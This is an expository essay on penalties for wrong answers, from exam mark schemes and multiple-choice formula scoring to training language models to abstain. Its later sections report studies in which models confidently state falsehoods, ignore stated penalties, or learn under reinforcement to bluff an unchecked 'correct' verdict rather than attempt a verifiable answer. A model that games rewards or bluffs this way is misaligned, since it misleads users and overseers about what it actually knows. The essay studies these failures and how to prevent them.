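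Some marks have stricter conditions. The key in AQA's *Mark scheme* (2022) for A-level mathematics includes "CSO" ("correct solution only"), which makes a mark depend on the solution and not just its last line. Cambridge International's *4021/02 Cambridge O Level* (2023) has a similar label, "nfww" ("not from wrong working").

Examiners can apply the same principle to a single step. AQA's *GCSE Mathematics 8300/2H Higher Tier Paper 2 Calculator Mark scheme* (2024), for an exam that students usually take at 16, covers a question whose answer is 125 × 0.32 − 80 × 0.35 = 40 − 28 = 12. A student who gets as far as 40 earns the method mark, unless the 40 came from 80 × 0.5, which gives the right number only by coincidence.

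The American Advanced Placement (AP) Calculus exam does more to separate credit for the answer from credit for the argument. In one part of a 2025 question, students had to find when an invasive plant covered the largest area. College Board's *AP Calculus AB Sample Student Responses and Scoring Commentary* (2025) includes a response from a student who found the right time and showed that the area changed from growing to shrinking at that time. This proves that the area reached a local maximum but doesn't rule out a larger area at another time, so the student earned the answer point but not the justification point. Another student gave the same time with no justification from calculus and earned neither point. The answer point therefore required some relevant reasoning, but not a complete argument.

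### Right answers without working

Method marks are straightforward to award when the student shows the method. If a student writes only a right answer, the examiner has to assume a value for $S$. The boards' rules in effect set different defaults for that value, and they also determine who bears the burden of proof.

Under Pearson Edexcel's *Mark Scheme (Results)* (2025) for an International GCSE, a correct answer normally earns full marks without working, but earns 0 if the working clearly shows that the student reached it by an incorrect method. AQA tells GCSE examiners to penalise students only when there is no doubt that the answer came from incorrect working. Examiners who follow *Physics*, a guide from Scotland's exam board, SQA, give all three marks for the correct answer, "5.0 Ω", even without working, because they treat the choice of formula and the substitution of numbers as implied.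 They give no marks for a wrong answer of "4.0 Ω" without working.

On questions that Pearson Edexcel labels "working required", a right answer is not enough on its own. One such question asks how many tins of paint will cover a stage. Dividing the area of 57 by the 4 that each tin covers gives 14.25, so the answer is 15 tins. Because the number is rounded up, any area above 56 and up to 60 gives 15, so a student could miscalculate the area and still get the right answer. Examiners therefore accept 15 only from correct working.

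Under the New York State Education Department's *Algebra I Rating Guide* (2026), a correct answer with no working earns 1 mark on most two-mark questions, while a correct answer from an "obviously incorrect procedure" earns 0. On some questions worth 4 or 6 marks, a correct answer with no working still earns only 1. The guide makes students responsible for showing how they got their answers. In Pearson Edexcel's A-levels, examiners can sometimes infer the method from a right answer on a question worth 1 or 2 marks, but they need to see the method on longer questions.

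The AP Calculus exam decides for each point whether an answer needs supporting work. In a question about an invasive plant, students could earn the point for the average area "with or without supporting work", but they needed a supporting equation for a later answer. *Still Staying Out of the Gray Zone*, a post on the teachers' blog Math Medic, describes the first rule as a surprise because unsupported answers had usually earned nothing.

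These rules leave less to an examiner's personal philosophy, but examiners must still use judgement to apply words such as "clear", "obviously" and "no doubt". Some of Eisenkraft and Eisenkraft's graders thought that Student B had just drawn the slashes carelessly. An examiner who believed that would have to give full marks under AQA's rule, while a more suspicious colleague would not. Examiners may also look less closely once they see a right answer. In AQA's *GCSE Science* (2023), a commentary on marked scripts, an examiner who sees a correct final answer takes "a quick look at the working out" before awarding all six marks. Such a look would catch the wrong formula but could easily miss two errors that cancel out.

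### Listing several answers

A student who is unsure can also write down several answers and hope the examiner picks the right one. If examiners gave credit for a correct answer anywhere on the page, this would often work.

When a student gives more responses than a question asks for, examiners make wrong answers cancel right ones. AQA's *Mark scheme* (2022) for GCSE physics states the principle as "right + wrong = wrong". Each error cancels one correct response, so if a question asks for two things, a student who gives two right answers and one wrong one gets 1 mark out of 2. With two right and two wrong, the student gets 0.

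Mathematics examiners have similar rules for competing methods and extra answers. If a student in Pearson Edexcel's International GCSE shows several methods, the examiner marks the one that leads to the answer on the answer line. If that line is blank and the working contains no obvious answer, the student gets the lowest mark that any of the methods would earn. The International Baccalaureate withholds the last mark on one trigonometry question if a student lists any solution besides the correct one. Under College Board's *AP Calculus AB/BC 2025 Scoring Guidelines* (2025), a student who finds only two of a curve's three inflection points, with correct reasoning, can earn one of two marks, but only if the student names no false inflection points.

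Students who give an extra answer are not always trying to hedge. Cambridge International's *Science mark scheme terms for teachers* therefore has two instructions for a wrong answer given alongside a right one. "NOT" means the wrong answer cancels the right one, and "IGNORE" means the examiner should disregard the wrong answer. Mark scheme writers can then decide which wrong answers reveal a misunderstanding and which are harmless.

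### The fairness argument

The graders who defended Student B on grounds of fairness had noticed a real problem. If Student A had also crossed out the 6s, but on scrap paper, the two students would know equally little about fractions, yet most graders would give Student A more marks. Exam rules can produce the same result. On a two-mark question, a student who hides the bad method would normally get 2 marks from Pearson Edexcel and 1 in New York, while a student who shows it would get 0 from both.

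One reply is that a grader can mark only the evidence. Suppose nine students in ten divide properly, the tenth crosses out the 6s, and all ten write only 1/4. Each bare answer then has a 90% chance of coming from sound reasoning. If a paper shows the crossed-out 6s, that chance is close to zero. Giving both papers full marks would ignore this difference and treat Student B the same as the nine students who can simplify fractions.

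That justifies different marks for different papers, but students can still gain marks by hiding a bad method. Henderson and colleagues propose putting the burden of proof on students, which removes this incentive because an answer without working earns little, whatever the method behind it. Their proposal also penalizes students who reason correctly in their heads. To protect such students, Eisenkraft and Eisenkraft's rubric gives full marks to correct answers without working.

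For a simple skill, asking several varied questions avoids this trade-off. A student who simplifies fractions by crossing out matching digits will get 13/39 wrong even without showing any working, and a student who simplifies correctly in their head loses no marks. The case for requiring working is stronger for a long problem that a test can include only once, provided students know about the requirement before they start.

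## Do penalties for wrong answers stop students from guessing?

On a multiple-choice test, students can answer many varied questions in an hour, but they show no working, and a student who knows nothing can still pick the right option. Some test designers counter guessing by deducting part of a mark for each wrong answer and nothing for a blank. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* (Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow, 2023) traces the standard version, formula scoring, to a 1924 work by Holzinger.

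### Where the formula comes from

The size of the deduction follows from a simple assumption: a student either knows the answer or guesses blindly among all the options. Suppose each question has $C$ options and the student guesses on $G$ questions. On average, $G/C$ of the guesses are right and the other $W = G(C-1)/C$ are wrong, so there is one lucky right answer for every $C-1$ wrong ones. Subtracting the lucky answers from the total number right, $R$, leaves the number of answers the student knew:

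$$\text{score} = R - \frac{W}{C-1}$$

*NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests* (Frary, 1988) gives the example of a student who gets 25 right and 12 wrong and leaves 13 blank on a test with five options per question. The score is 25 − 12/4 = 22. If the student either knew the answer or guessed at random on each question they answered, they guessed on 15 questions and got 3 of them right, and they knew the other 22 of their 25 right answers. A student who knows nothing and guesses on all 40 questions of a four-option test will get about 10 right and 30 wrong, for a score of 10 − 30/3 = 0.

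Other deductions can give very different results. Kanzow and colleagues found 21 scoring rules in 258 sources, with penalties of up to 3 marks for one wrong answer. They calculated the average score under each rule for a student who knows half the answers on a five-option test and guesses the rest, and the results ranged from −60% to 92%. Counting right answers gives 60%, and formula scoring gives 50%, the share the student knows.

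### Why guessing can still pay

Students who are unsure of an answer can often rule out at least one option. Frary imagines a student who doesn't know the answer to any of 15 four-option questions but can rule out one wrong option on each. Guessing among the other three gives 5 right answers and 10 wrong ones on average, a gain of 5 − 10/3 = 1⅔ marks. A student who can rule out two of five options on each of 24 questions gains an average of 4 marks by guessing.

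More generally, if a wrong answer costs $d$ marks and a student has a probability $p$ of being right, answering brings an average of

$$p - (1-p)\,d$$

marks, which is positive when $p$ is greater than $d/(1+d)$. Under formula scoring, $d$ is $1/(C-1)$ and the threshold is $1/C$, exactly the chance of a blind guess being right. So a blind guess neither gains nor loses marks on average, and any better guess gains some. A test designer who wanted students to answer only when they were more than 50% sure would have to deduct a full mark for each error. For a threshold of 75%, the deduction would have to be 3 marks.

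Test makers once told students not to guess if they were unsure. Frary recounts that the psychometrician Frederick Davis objected to this in 1967, because students who ignored the instruction would tend to outscore equally able students who obeyed it. He proposed telling students to answer if they could rule out an option or even had a hunch, and to leave a question blank only if they would be guessing wildly. By 1988 almost all instructions for formula scoring included similar advice, so a student who follows them will still guess often.

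The deduction also leaves lucky answers with full marks. Suppose a student guesses blindly on 15 five-option questions and gets 6 right instead of the expected 3. After losing a quarter mark for each of the 9 wrong answers, the student still gains 6 − 9/4 = 3.75 marks. Formula scoring cancels the gain from guessing only on average, and Frary notes that an exceptionally lucky student does as well relative to other students as on a test without penalties.

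The score also doesn't depend on why the student chose an option. In Yasuda and Taniguchi's physics survey, students who had studied forces but missed at least one subquestion still got question 16 right 52% of the time. With five options and a penalty of a quarter of a mark, they would average 0.52 − 0.48 × 0.25 = 0.40 marks on that question, while blind guessers would average 0. The penalty also gives these students little reason to leave the question blank, because someone who confidently applies a wrong rule doesn't think they are guessing.

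### Who leaves questions blank?

Penalties make some students answer fewer questions. Baldiga (2014), in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, gave 406 people from the Boston area practice questions from the SAT II history tests, which American students took when applying to college. She varied whether wrong answers lost marks. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty, but women answered significantly fewer than men when there was one, although the two groups knew the material equally well and were equally confident. Differences in attitudes to risk explained less than half of the gap.

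Among people with the same knowledge, those who skipped questions scored significantly worse. People who skip questions are not necessarily bad at arithmetic. *Shut Up And Guess*, a forum post, describes a postgraduate class in which most students had science degrees, yet everyone except the writer had answered "don't know" to some questions when guessing would have earned them marks. That is only an anecdote, but Frary cites surveys in which some test takers wrongly believed that random guessing was likely to lower their scores.

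Under formula scoring, a blank is worth as much on average as a blind guess, so skipping a question lowers a student's expected score only if they would have guessed better than chance. Frary reports several studies in which people went back to questions they had skipped and got more right than chance would predict. However, in a large 1984 study, Angoff and Schrader concluded that such answers would do no better than chance. Albanese reanalysed their data two years later and disagreed about one phase of the study. A student with a 30% chance of getting a five-option question right loses an average of 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.125 marks by leaving it blank, or one mark for every eight such blanks. That is a small loss in a course grade, but it could decide a place at a selective university.

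Studies of real exams often find that women skip more questions, but the effect on their scores varies:

- In about 10,000 mathematics tests, women skipped more questions than men when a blank earned a mark and a wrong answer earned none. Iriberri and Rey-Biel, in *Brave Boys and Play-It-Safe Girls*, conclude that a gender-neutral rule has to give blanks and wrong answers the same score.
- In a Finnish economics course with penalties, women skipped more questions on the second exam than men who had done equally well on the first, and lost marks as a result. They did no worse on similar open-ended questions, according to *Gender Differences in Multiple-choice Questions And the Risk of Losing Points* (2023).
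- On Turkey's college admissions test, the gap depends on the subject and the difficulty of the question, and in literature it reverses (Saygin and Atwater, 2021, *Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests*).

Whether men or women skip more questions also depends on ability. WIAReport's *Research Examines How Men and Women Differ in Answering Multiple-Choice Test Questions* (2024) describes an exam on which women skipped more questions than men in the top half of candidates, but men skipped more in the bottom fifth. The difference in caution can be slight. Estimates on the economics site VoxEU suggest that able men answer once they are about 26% sure and able women once they are about 27% sure.

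The strongest evidence that penalties need not harm women comes from a randomised experiment. Perrone and Funk (2016), in *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, divided the final exam of a microeconomics course at a Spanish university into one part with penalties and one without. More than 500 students took it, and the questions that carried penalties varied randomly between students. Women did better than men on both parts, and their lead was larger on the part with penalties. Risk-averse students answered differently, but their overall scores were no lower. Able students did relatively better with penalties, and more of the able students were women.

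This is consistent with Baldiga's result that skipping questions lowers scores. A cautious student loses a little on each well-founded guess she doesn't make, but a student who knows more loses fewer marks to wrong answers. In a course where the women know more, the second effect can outweigh the first. The experiment covers only one course, so it can't show what happens where men and women are equally well prepared.

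Removing penalties wouldn't necessarily make multiple-choice tests neutral between men and women either. Griselda (2020) studied students who were randomly assigned exams with different proportions of multiple-choice questions and no deduction for errors. Raising the proportion by 10 percentage points widened men's lead over women in mathematics by 0.026 standard deviations, about half of the overall gap.

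### Less luck or more caution?

The main argument for penalties is that luck makes scores less accurate. If two students know equally little and both guess on 40 five-option questions, one could easily get five more right than the other. If both leave the questions blank, they get the same score.

The improvement comes entirely from the blanks. When all students answer all $N$ questions, $W$ is $N - R$, and the formula becomes

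$$\text{score} = \frac{C\,R - N}{C-1}.$$

If no student leaves a blank, subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer ranks students in the same order as counting their right answers. Penalties also cancelled out in the earlier GRPO training example because no answer in the group was blank. So when students guess despite the penalty, luck affects the ranking as much as it would without one.

Blanks also hide partial knowledge, because a student who has narrowed five options to two looks the same as one who has no idea if both skip the question. Direr's *How to score a multiple choice test?* models this trade-off and finds that formula scoring and counting right answers estimate ability about equally well. With either method, a test would need about 30% more questions on average to match the accuracy of the best rule in the model. On short tests, that rule gives some credit for a blank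 so that unsure students skip. On long tests, where luck evens out more, it deducts marks for blanks so that everyone answers. In simulations, encouraging everyone to answer became efficient only on tests with more than 80 questions.

Experiments haven't shown a consistent advantage for penalties. Frary reviewed the research and concluded that the benefits and harms are generally minimal. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* (Vanderoost, Janssen and colleagues, 2018) cites more favourable studies, in which penalties made scores more reliable, meaning that students would score more consistently on similar tests.

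However, higher reliability is weaker support than it seems, because penalties could make a test more reliable but less valid, that is, a worse measure of what it is supposed to measure. If some people are consistently reluctant to guess, they will lose marks on every test with penalties, and their scores will be consistent partly for that reason. In 1977, Rowley and Traub similarly objected that if even a few students misjudge when to guess, the test partly measures their judgement about guessing.

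How much this matters depends on who loses marks. According to Vanderoost and colleagues, Espinosa and Gardeazabal found that penalties disadvantage students who avoid risk, but mainly those who know little. Espinosa and Gardeazabal considered the gain in accuracy more important and argued for larger penalties. Pekkarinen, however, found that women taking the entrance exam for Finnish universities skipped more questions than was best for their chances of admission.

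Penalties can also give equally misinformed students different scores. If two students wrongly rule out the correct option, the one who follows the instructions and guesses among the rest is certain to lose marks, while the one too timid to guess loses nothing. Deciding whether to answer also takes time, and Frary warns that students who agonise over it may not reach questions they could have answered.

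The case for penalties is therefore strongest when many students would otherwise guess blindly on many questions. Frary's examples are very difficult tests with low pass marks and tests of speed, where students could fill in the remaining answers at random just before time runs out. Even then, he would use penalties only if they improved the scores meaningfully. In most classroom tests, students know enough to rule out something on most questions, so they rarely guess blindly. A penalty would still make cautious students skip questions on which a guess would, on average, have gained them marks.

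### Tests that dropped the penalty

Chile removed the penalty from its national college entry exam in 2015. Coffman and Klinowski (2020), in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap*, found that women had skipped many more questions than men under the penalty and that removing it reduced this gap. This also narrowed the gap in scores, mainly among high-performing students and in mathematics, social science and chemistry. Because the exam was real and had high stakes, this evidence is more relevant to admissions policy than Baldiga's experiment. However, the study compares students from different years, so other changes between those years could have affected the results.

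In Chile, the women who benefited from the removal of penalties were mostly strong students, while in Perrone and Funk's experiment strong students did relatively better with penalties. Both studies found that penalties change who answers, but a national admissions test and a single economics course differ in too many ways to say why the findings on who gains conflict.

In 2014 the College Board, which runs the SAT, announced a redesign of the test that included dropping its quarter-mark penalty for wrong answers. It presented the redesign in terms of equity, fairness and readiness for college and careers, according to Compass Prep, a test-preparation company. These broad aims don't explain the decision about penalties, but the research supports a practical case for it. Without a penalty, the best strategy is the same for everyone and can be explained in one sentence, and the test probably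 loses little accuracy. Compass Prep argues that the redesign hurt women, but the redesign changed more than the scoring rule, so its effect on women is weak evidence about penalties.

### Letting students rule out options

Much of the trouble with penalties arises because a student who has narrowed the options to two must either guess or earn nothing. Elimination testing instead lets students strike out every option they believe is wrong and earn marks for each one they correctly eliminate.

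Bond, Bodger and colleagues (2013), in *Negatively-Marked MCQ Assessments That Reward Partial Knowledge Do Not Introduce Gender Bias*, compared an elimination format with ordinary penalties on five-option questions. In the ordinary format, a right answer earned 4 marks and a wrong one lost 1. In the elimination format, students earned 1 mark for each wrong option they struck out and lost 4 for striking out the right one, so striking out an option at random gains nothing on average. The table shows a student's expected mark after correctly narrowing the options.

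| Options left | Average marks from guessing, ordinary format | Marks from stopping there, elimination format |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |

A student with two options left in the elimination format is sure of 3 marks. Crossing out one more at random would either raise the score to 4 or lower it to −1, an average of 1.5, so even a fairly bold student should stop.

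Bond and colleagues had students at Swansea University answer the same 25 questions in both formats. With elimination, the average score rose from 44.0% to 48.3% among 136 first-year students and from 34.6% to 38.0% among 40 second-year students. As the table shows, this is because elimination gives more marks for the same partial knowledge, so the rise is not evidence that students knew more. The students reported feeling more relaxed, but the test was voluntary and many had not revised for it.

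The study found no significant difference between men's and women's scores in either format, but it was too small to rule one out. First-year men averaged 46.1% in the ordinary format and first-year women 42.3%, and with so few students the true gap could be anything from slightly in women's favour to about 9 points in men's.

An examiner who doesn't want average marks to rise can give fewer marks for partial knowledge. For example, giving 1.5 marks instead of 3 to a student who narrows the answer to two options would match the average from guessing between them, without the student needing to guess. Vanderoost and colleagues tested elimination, with a scoring rule adapted to keep averages from rising, in the final exams of 683 medical students in Belgium. First-year master's students took paediatrics with elimination and gynaecology with ordinary penalties, and second-year students did the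 reverse.

Elimination reduced the number of blanks without raising average grades, and Vanderoost and colleagues found strong indications that students guessed less. Blanks fell partly because a student who can rule out only one option now has something to write down. Students also preferred elimination and reported less stress, though only 27% answered the questionnaire. The researchers could not randomly assign students to scoring methods, but the results were similar in both courses, which makes it less likely that they were due to a difference between the two year groups.

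In other formats, students give even more detail. Petrova (2026), in *Women score higher than men on fluid intelligence tests*, reports on a study in which women outscored men when people could spread their answer across the options according to their confidence. Elimination and confidence both show how far a student has narrowed the choice, which a blank doesn't. They don't show how the student narrowed it, so someone who strikes out four wrong options for bad reasons still gets full marks.

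## Do the same penalties stop language models from guessing?

Developers mostly compare language models on tests with answer-only scoring, where a guess can gain a mark but can't lose one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring is one reason models confidently state falsehoods. They asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

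Some of these errors begin in the first stage of training, when a model learns from a large body of text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to make up at least 20% of birthdays, because birthdays follow no pattern it could learn.

Their argument about grading explains why later training doesn't replace these errors with "I don't know". Suppose two models both answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 30, one responds "I don't know", while the other guesses and gets 3 right. The second model scores higher, 73 to 70, despite making 27 false statements. Answer-only rewards have the same effect during training. If a GRPO group contains one right answer, two wrong ones and one "I don't know", the wrong answers and the "I don't know" all get an advantage of −0.58, so training discourages "I don't know" as strongly as a false answer.

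### A stated confidence threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose adding an instruction to each question that tells the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$ points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. If $p$ is the probability of being right and $d$ is the penalty, the average score from answering is $p - (1-p)\,d$. With $d = t/(1-t)$, this equals $(p-t)/(1-t)$, which is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. Classroom formula scoring is the case $t = 1/C$, where $C$ is the number of options, which gives a penalty of $1/(C-1)$.

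| Threshold $t$ | Penalty | Average if 60% sure | Average if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (formula scoring, four options) | 1/3 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3 | −1 |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for $t = 0.75$, but their formula gives 3.)

Stating the threshold matters because a model that answers more often does best under a mild penalty, while one that abstains more often does best under a severe penalty. A single imperfect model could in principle do best at every threshold, but only if the test instructions state which one applies. Kalai and colleagues also want the rule added to the popular tests, since a separate test of hallucination would do little while the others still rewarded guessing.

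Few benchmarks penalise errors so far. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades answers from 1 to 10 and may still rank "I don't know" below an answer containing falsehoods. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) finds the same problem in four other widely used benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. The main exception is an index that Jackson and colleagues introduced in 2025, which deducts one point for each wrong answer. Ravikumar reports that only 3 of 36 models scored above zero on it, so the other 33 would have done at least as well by declining every question.

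*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) applies classroom formula scoring to multiple-choice tests of models, with the penalty written into the prompt. This works only if the model changes its behaviour in response to the stated penalty.

### Telling a model about the penalty

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 models that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points and that "I don't know" would lose none. With a penalty of 100, answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 99% likely to be right. On 1,273 medical questions, no model ever abstained at any penalty, although between 6% and 36% of their answers were wrong. At a penalty of 100, even a model with 6% wrong answers would average about −5 points per question.

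On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, some models abstained more when they faced a penalty. GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% without a penalty to 21% with a penalty of 100. On one school mathematics problem, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that "I don't know" was the safest response but then gave a wrong number.

Those models date from 2024 and 2025. In a 2026 case study by Kalai and colleagues, four leading models did abstain more as the stated threshold rose. But *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four still scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

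A higher abstention rate doesn't prove that a model is following the threshold. Moon's own experiment shows this with 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) and 500 short factual questions. With a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with the line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by only 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered the rate by 5.5 points.

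Models that already abstain on over 90% of questions have little room to abstain more. Moon therefore also points to four other models whose abstention rates stayed between 38% and 66%, rising by at most 3.4 points. In another test, Moon gave the small models the probability that an answer was correct and asked whether to submit it. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means applying it perfectly, they averaged 0.04. So the small models responded to the wording of the instructions but hardly at all to the size of the penalty.

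### Training with the penalty

Putting the penalty into the training reward has a much larger effect. Mohamadi and colleagues trained separate copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition-style questions. Each copy received 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a fixed penalty for a wrong answer.

| Penalty | Threshold | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Right when it answers |
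|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

A penalty of 1 prevented about six errors for every right answer lost. Part of this gain came from better formatting, because badly formatted answers counted as wrong and fell from 1.6% to 0.2%. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 reduced right answers by 19 percentage points and errors by only 2.5. That trade is still worthwhile if an error does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good. Under that scoring, the model trained with a penalty of 10 averages 0.35 points per question, compared with 0.30 for the model trained with a penalty of 5.

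Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a smaller model on logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. Without a penalty, about 15% of its answers were wrong. With penalties between 1 and 5, fewer than 2% were wrong, and the model abstained mostly on the hard puzzles. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for abstaining instead. A right answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned −1, and "I don't know" earned $a$. If a model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $2p - 1$ on average, so it beats abstaining when $p$ is greater than $(1+a)/2$. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Granite model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on four-option medical questions.

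| Reward $a$ | Threshold | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

An abstention reward of −0.5 is classroom formula scoring on a different scale. Adding 0.5 to every reward and dividing by 1.5 turns 1, −1 and −0.5 into 1, −1/3 and 0, the usual marks for a four-option question. After training with this rule, both models answered every question, although before training they had abstained on about 7% when given the option. Under formula scoring, a guess that is better than chance earns more on average than skipping the question, for models as for students.

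With the highest reward, Qwen's rate of wrong answers was 22.2 percentage points lower than the untrained model's when it had no option to abstain, and its rate of right answers was 19.5 points lower. Granite stopped answering altogether. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be chance, but the change in Granite is too large for that.

The opposite failure occurred on MATH problems. Granite chose "I don't know" 0.03% of the time before reinforcement learning with $a = -0.25$ and 0% of the time afterward. Jha and colleagues sampled eight answers per question, so only about one in 400 of these groups would contain an abstention for training to reinforce.

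To get around this, they first trained Granite on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, it answered 35% of questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 39%. Reinforcement learning alone had given 66% right and 34% wrong, so right answers were 31 percentage points lower and wrong answers only 8 points lower. The comparison is rough because the two runs used different abstention rewards, but random replacement is a poor way to teach a model which questions to skip.

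### One model for many thresholds

Training a separate model for each penalty is inconvenient, and Kalai and colleagues' proposal requires one model that adapts to the threshold in the prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model by varying the penalty between questions. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across their separately trained models.

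*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) attributes similar failures partly to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If a group contains two wrong answers and two abstentions, the wrong answers get an advantage of −1 and the abstentions get +1, whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9. The size of the penalty affects the advantages only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare. Without the division, the advantages would be ±0.5 for a penalty of 1 and ±4.5 for a penalty of 9.

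Without the division, questions with very large penalties can dominate training. He and colleagues therefore multiply all the rewards at a threshold $t$ by $(1-t)^b$ and gradually raise $b$ from 0 to 1. This doesn't move the threshold, because it scales the rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions equally. By the end of training, a right answer earns $1-t$ and a wrong one loses $t$.

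As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their 4-billion-parameter model went from abstaining on 19% of questions to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from 68% to 81%. The model clearly responded to the threshold, although 81% is still below the highest threshold of 90%. The division can't fully explain the earlier failures, because Mohamadi and colleagues had already left it out. The rescaling or some other difference between the experiments probably mattered too.

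Abstention learned in training can also be fragile. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model to abstain at stated thresholds. At a threshold of 0.75, the model answered only 1% of questions, but also asking it to reply in a few words raised that share to more than 90%.

It is hard to tell how far companies use such penalties to train the models they release. The study by He and colleagues involved researchers at ByteDance, but it reports a research result and doesn't describe a product. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* accepts that current evaluations set the wrong incentives, but that doesn't show what rewards the company uses. Mohamadi and colleagues note that the makers of leading reasoning models have not documented their reward functions.

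### When bluffing pays better than trying

The collapses into constant abstention are examples of a wider problem, in which a reward gives credit for a particular response without checking it. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies when training drives a model towards that response.

In one of their examples, a model must decide whether a short program is correct. It can answer "buggy" and give an input that makes the program fail, which a computer can confirm, or it can answer "correct", which no set of tests can fully prove. The model gets a reward of $b$ for "correct" without any check, $r$ for "buggy" with a failing input, and nothing for "buggy" with an input that doesn't make the program fail. When the program is buggy, bluffing with "correct" always gets $b$, while honestly trying to find a failing input gets $pr$ on average, where $p$ is the model's success rate.

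In a GRPO group of $n$ answers to a buggy program, of which $k$ are bluffs and the rest honest attempts, the expected advantage of a bluff is

$$\frac{n-k}{n}\,(b - pr)$$

if the algorithm leaves out the division by the standard deviation. Training therefore favours the bluff when $b$ is greater than $pr$ and the honest attempt when $pr/b$ is greater than 1. A student faces a similar choice if examiners give full marks to a bare answer but deduct marks for any mistake in the working.

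Most of Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments use a logic task in which the model decides whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. Answering that it follows earned a reward of 0.6, even without a valid proof. Answering that it doesn't follow earned $r$, but only with a correct list of everything that does. With a success rate of 0.77 on that list, $r$ must exceed 0.6/0.77, or about 0.78, for the second answer to earn more on average. With $r$ at 0.62, the model stopped giving the honest verdict on statements that don't follow. With $r$ at 0.83, it still gave the honest verdict on about 95% of them after 100 training steps.

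The rule for abstention is a special case. If the penalty for a wrong answer is $\lambda$, adding $\lambda$ to every reward means that a wrong answer earns 0, "I don't know" always earns $\lambda$, and a right answer earns $1 + \lambda$. The threshold $pr/b = 1$ then becomes $p = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$, the same as before. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this with a model that got about 70% of its answers to school mathematics problems right, so its break-even penalty was 2.34. The model almost never abstained when trained with a quarter of that penalty, but with four times that penalty it abstained on at least 99% of problems, including all those it had solved in all eight attempts before training. It would have kept answering those if it had applied the threshold to each question separately.

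### How a run crosses the threshold

The ratio $pr/b$ changes during training because the success rate $p$ changes. If a checker rewards only valid evidence, the model gets better at producing it, and a ratio that starts slightly below the threshold can rise above it. Meanwhile, bluffs replace honest attempts. The race in the title is between these two changes, and the model keeps making honest attempts if $p$ rises far enough before they disappear.

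Bottman and Oblomkov tested this explanation with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random. The chance of a reward equalled the starting success rate, so the average reward was the same at first, but better evidence didn't increase it. They ran the checker and the lottery four times each on the logic task, with a starting ratio of 0.95. With the checker, honest verdicts fell to between 6% and 48% of cases, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. The success rate had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised the ratio to about 1.07. All four lottery runs ended with honest verdicts on at most 1% of cases. At a starting ratio of 0.80, runs with the checker also collapsed, because honest attempts disappeared before the success rate had risen enough.

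Honesty can also dip at first in a run that starts above the threshold. Training the model to answer "correct" on correct programs also makes that answer more common on buggy ones. This effect fades once the model's verdicts on correct programs are nearly unanimous, because groups with identical rewards provide no training signal. For honesty to rise from the first step, the ratio has to exceed $1 + \kappa$, where $\kappa$ measures the strength of this effect. One model trained to judge code, with a starting ratio of 1.25, went from identifying 66% of buggy programs to 0%, then recovered to 39% by the end.

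Rewarding "buggy" too heavily causes the reverse problem, where the model starts calling correct programs buggy. Bottman and Oblomkov trained two code models at ratios of 2 and 3 and tested them on equal numbers of correct and buggy programs.

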